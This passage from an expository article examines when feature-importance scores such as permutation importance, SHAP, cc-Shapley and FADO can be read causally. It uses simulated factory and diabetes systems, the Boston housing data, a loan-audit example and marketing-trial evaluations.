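3. None of the other features is a consequence of the feature.
4. The data cover the values under comparison for every kind of row.

Analysts can sometimes block a confounding path without measuring the confounder. If size affected personnel only through a staffing plan, including the plan as a feature would be enough. But adding features indiscriminately can do harm, because holding a collider constant can open a new path.

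The unrecorded batch size violates the condition on confounding paths, while the mediator m and the glucose reading violate the condition on consequences. In the simulated factory with all four features, the main problem is coverage, because few 300-unit batches have the workforce of a 900-unit batch.

An ordinary accuracy test can support only the first condition, and only for combinations that occur in the data. Whether the other features block the confounding paths and exclude consequences depends on what causes what in the real world. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, write that the assumptions that would make feature scores causal are "rarely stated and even more rarely satisfied".

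A single model usually can't meet the conditions for all its features at once. In the system with a mediator, a model that includes both x and m gives the correct effect of m but not the total effect of x. To estimate that total effect, an analyst should leave m out. A table with one pseudo-coefficient per feature is therefore likely to mix total and direct effects, even if the data contain no hidden confounders.

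Zhao and Hastie also applied their analysis to air pollution and house values in Boston. They assumed that pollution doesn't affect any other feature in the data and that those features block all confounding paths. With random forests, boosted trees and Bayesian trees, predicted house values hardly changed with nitrogen oxides until a concentration of about 0.67 on the dataset's scale, where they dropped. Zhao and Hastie leave open whether pollution or remaining confounding explains the drop. With data on 398 car models, the same three methods gave conflicting results on whether slower acceleration goes with better or worse fuel economy, so at least one of them must have approximated the mean outcome badly.

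Even a correct causal estimate may hold only under current practices. Zhao and Hastie describe a model that predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients with asthma. Hospitals had been admitting these patients directly to intensive care, where they received better treatment. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home could have endangered patients with asthma.

### From reliance to squared effects

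Error-based scores also have a causal reading under strict conditions. Fisher and colleagues proved a formula for a treatment T that each person either receives (T = 1) or doesn't (T = 0). If a model predicts the true mean outcome, its reliance on the treatment under squared error is

1 + (Var(T) / V) × Σ [(average effect)² + variance of the effect],

where the sum adds one term for the treated people and one for the untreated. V is the average variance in the outcome that the treatment and the other features leave unexplained. "Variance of the effect" refers to differences in the average effect between people with different values of the other features.

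The formula assumes that treatment is as good as random among people who match on the other features, and that every kind of person has some chance of receiving it and some chance of not receiving it. In the example with unrecorded batch size, reliance on personnel was 9 although its effect was 0, because nothing in the data accounted for this confounder.

When the assumptions do hold, reliance still says less than a causal effect. Suppose that half the patients in a study receive a drug, so that Var(T) is 0.25, and that V is 1. If the drug raises every patient's outcome by 2, the model's reliance on it is

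1 + 0.25 × (4 + 4) = 3.

If the drug lowers every outcome by 2, reliance is also 3. It is still 3 if the drug raises the outcome by 2 for half the patients and lowers it by 2 for the other half, with both groups equally likely to receive it. A doctor would use these three drugs very differently. If only 10 percent of patients receive the drug, Var(T) falls to 0.09 and reliance to 1.72, although the drug works as before.

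One advantage of the squaring is that, as with the parabola, the error-based score reveals an effect that averages to zero, like the third drug's.

Khan, Saarela and Kustra (2025), in *Marginal and Conditional Importance Measures from Machine Learning Models*, extended the result to treatments with several categories and to continuous features, measuring importance as a difference between errors rather than a ratio. Their simulations compared XGBoost's scores with the true values. When the features were independent, the scores approached the true values as the training data grew. When five other features accounted for about 93 percent of the variance of the feature under study, that feature's true score was 8, but XGBoost's estimate was still too low with 50,000 training rows. A regression with the correct formula got the score right at every sample size, so the data contained enough information,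 but XGBoost failed to learn it.

### Interventions on the model itself

The conditions for a causal reading may not matter to an auditor. Suppose a bank uses a model to decide on loans, and an auditor changes only the recorded sex on an application and runs the model again. Any change in the output is a causal effect of that entry on the model's decision. No confounder can explain it, because the auditor made the change and left everything else the same.

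Zhao (2024), in *Causal Perspectives on “Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables”*, distinguishes explaining a machine from explaining the real world. When the outcome is the model's own output, the assumption of no unmeasured confounding holds automatically. Fisher and colleagues similarly describe scrambling a feature as an intervention and want to know how it affects the model's performance.

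This argument can justify even the pseudo-coefficient of 1.6 for personnel. Suppose the factory sets its energy budget with the model that lacks batch size. Adding workers would raise the budget by 1.6 per unit of personnel, although it would not change energy use. Someone who wants to know why the budget went up therefore needs the pseudo-coefficient rather than the causal effect, which is zero.

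An auditor still has to decide what else should change along with the feature. Joshua Loftus, a statistician, distinguishes how a model's output responds when only one feature changes from how it responds when related features change too. The second comparison can reveal indirect discrimination. In the COMPAS analysis, for example, changing only the race entry misses any influence race has through prior convictions.

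The same problem arises when one input is computed from another. Zhao considers a model that returns its second input. If another formula computes that input by multiplying the first input by a third variable, changing the first input changes the output, even though the model doesn't use it directly. For example, a bank's loan model might use a credit rating that a separate program calculates partly from income. An auditor who changed income only in the final table would miss its effect through the rating.

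Researchers can also use scores to choose which causes to investigate, since computing scores takes little work compared with running a controlled experiment. Zhao and Hastie recommend this use, but they want a carefully designed study to test each hypothesis.

Flaxman, Carr and colleagues (2026), in *FADO*, provide some evidence on how well such suggestions work. They compared several scores with the true effects of interventions in eight kinds of simulated system, with 500 systems of each kind. Correlations with the true effects ranged from 0.25 to 0.62 for permutation importance and from 0.34 to 0.64 for SHAP. Each feature's plain correlation with the outcome did at least as well in every case, scoring 0.52 to 0.64. This may be because a plain correlation includes effects that pass through mediators, while the other two scores can leave them out.

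So all of these scores contain some information about causes. But a researcher who investigated only high-scoring features could miss a cause like x in the mediator example, whose score is zero because the model already has m.

### Scores that use causal knowledge

Ordinary conditional SHAP treats the features it has already revealed as observations. In the diabetes example, it calculates what carbohydrates add once the glucose reading is known, which produces the misleading negative score. Martin and Haufe's method, cc-Shapley, instead treats the revealed features as if someone had *set* their values. Setting the glucose level would cut its link with both breakfast and diabetes, so carbohydrates would add no information about diabetes and would score zero.

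The researchers tested this idea on 3,000 random linear systems with eight features each, measuring how the coefficient of one feature changed when they accounted for a second. When the second feature was mainly a collider, treating it as an observation often changed the coefficient substantially, while treating it as an intervention left it almost unchanged. In a simulated diabetes dataset, ordinary Shapley values made a high body mass index appear to lower the risk of diabetes, and cc-Shapley removed this error. The method also changed the scores of some proteins in a real dataset on cell signaling, but there were no known true values to compare those scores with.

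The method assumes that the causal graph is known and that no confounders are missing from it. In the linear simulations, an algorithm recovered the graph from the data, but that algorithm requires linear relationships and noise that isn't normally distributed. The computation also grows quickly with the number of features, because the basic version considers every subset of the other features. With 20 features, that means 524,288 subsets for each feature.

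A nonzero cc-Shapley score doesn't mean that changing the feature would change the outcome. Glucose gets a positive score in the breakfast example because it helps diagnose diabetes, although lowering a patient's glucose before the test would not cure the disease. The method doesn't remove confounding either. If we apply its formula to the small energy system with size recorded, personnel gets a score of 0.8 per unit, half the original pseudo-coefficient. Personnel contributes nothing once someone has set the size, but its score still includes its contribution to predicting energy when size is unknown.

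FADO is designed to estimate causal effects. Flaxman and colleagues trained a neural network on simulated tables for which they could calculate the effect of intervening on each feature. For each feature in a new table, the network estimates how much the outcome would change if someone moved that feature from one standard deviation below its mean to one above. The analyst doesn't need to supply a causal graph.

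In the comparison with permutation importance and SHAP, FADO's estimates had correlations of 0.79 to 0.98 with the true effects, but the test systems came from the same families of simulations as the training data. Different causal systems can also produce identical data, especially when relationships are linear with normally distributed noise or when confounders are hidden. FADO then gives an average over the possible systems, weighted by how common they were in training. These weights come from the researchers' choice of simulations, and more rows of data can't correct them.

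Flaxman and colleagues also combined real features with simulated outcomes and added decoy columns that had no effect, so the correct estimate for each decoy was zero. On the linear version without hidden confounders, FADO estimated an average effect of 0.53 for decoys that were merely correlated with a true cause, compared with 0.01 for ordinary regression. FADO did better than regression on decoys calculated from the outcome, but its average estimate was still 0.52, compared with 1.04 for regression.

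A harder test used data from a marketing experiment in which a retailer randomly chose which customers received an e-mail about men's merchandise and recorded who visited its website. The researchers added a noisy copy of the outcome as a column. FADO estimated an effect of 1.03 for the copy and −0.01 for the e-mail, so it failed to detect the effect of the real treatment. SHAP also ranked the copy first.

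FADO did better on 124 real randomized trials without decoys. Its estimates of the treatment effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the trial results. CausalPFN, a similar method that requires the analyst to specify the treatment column, reached 0.96.
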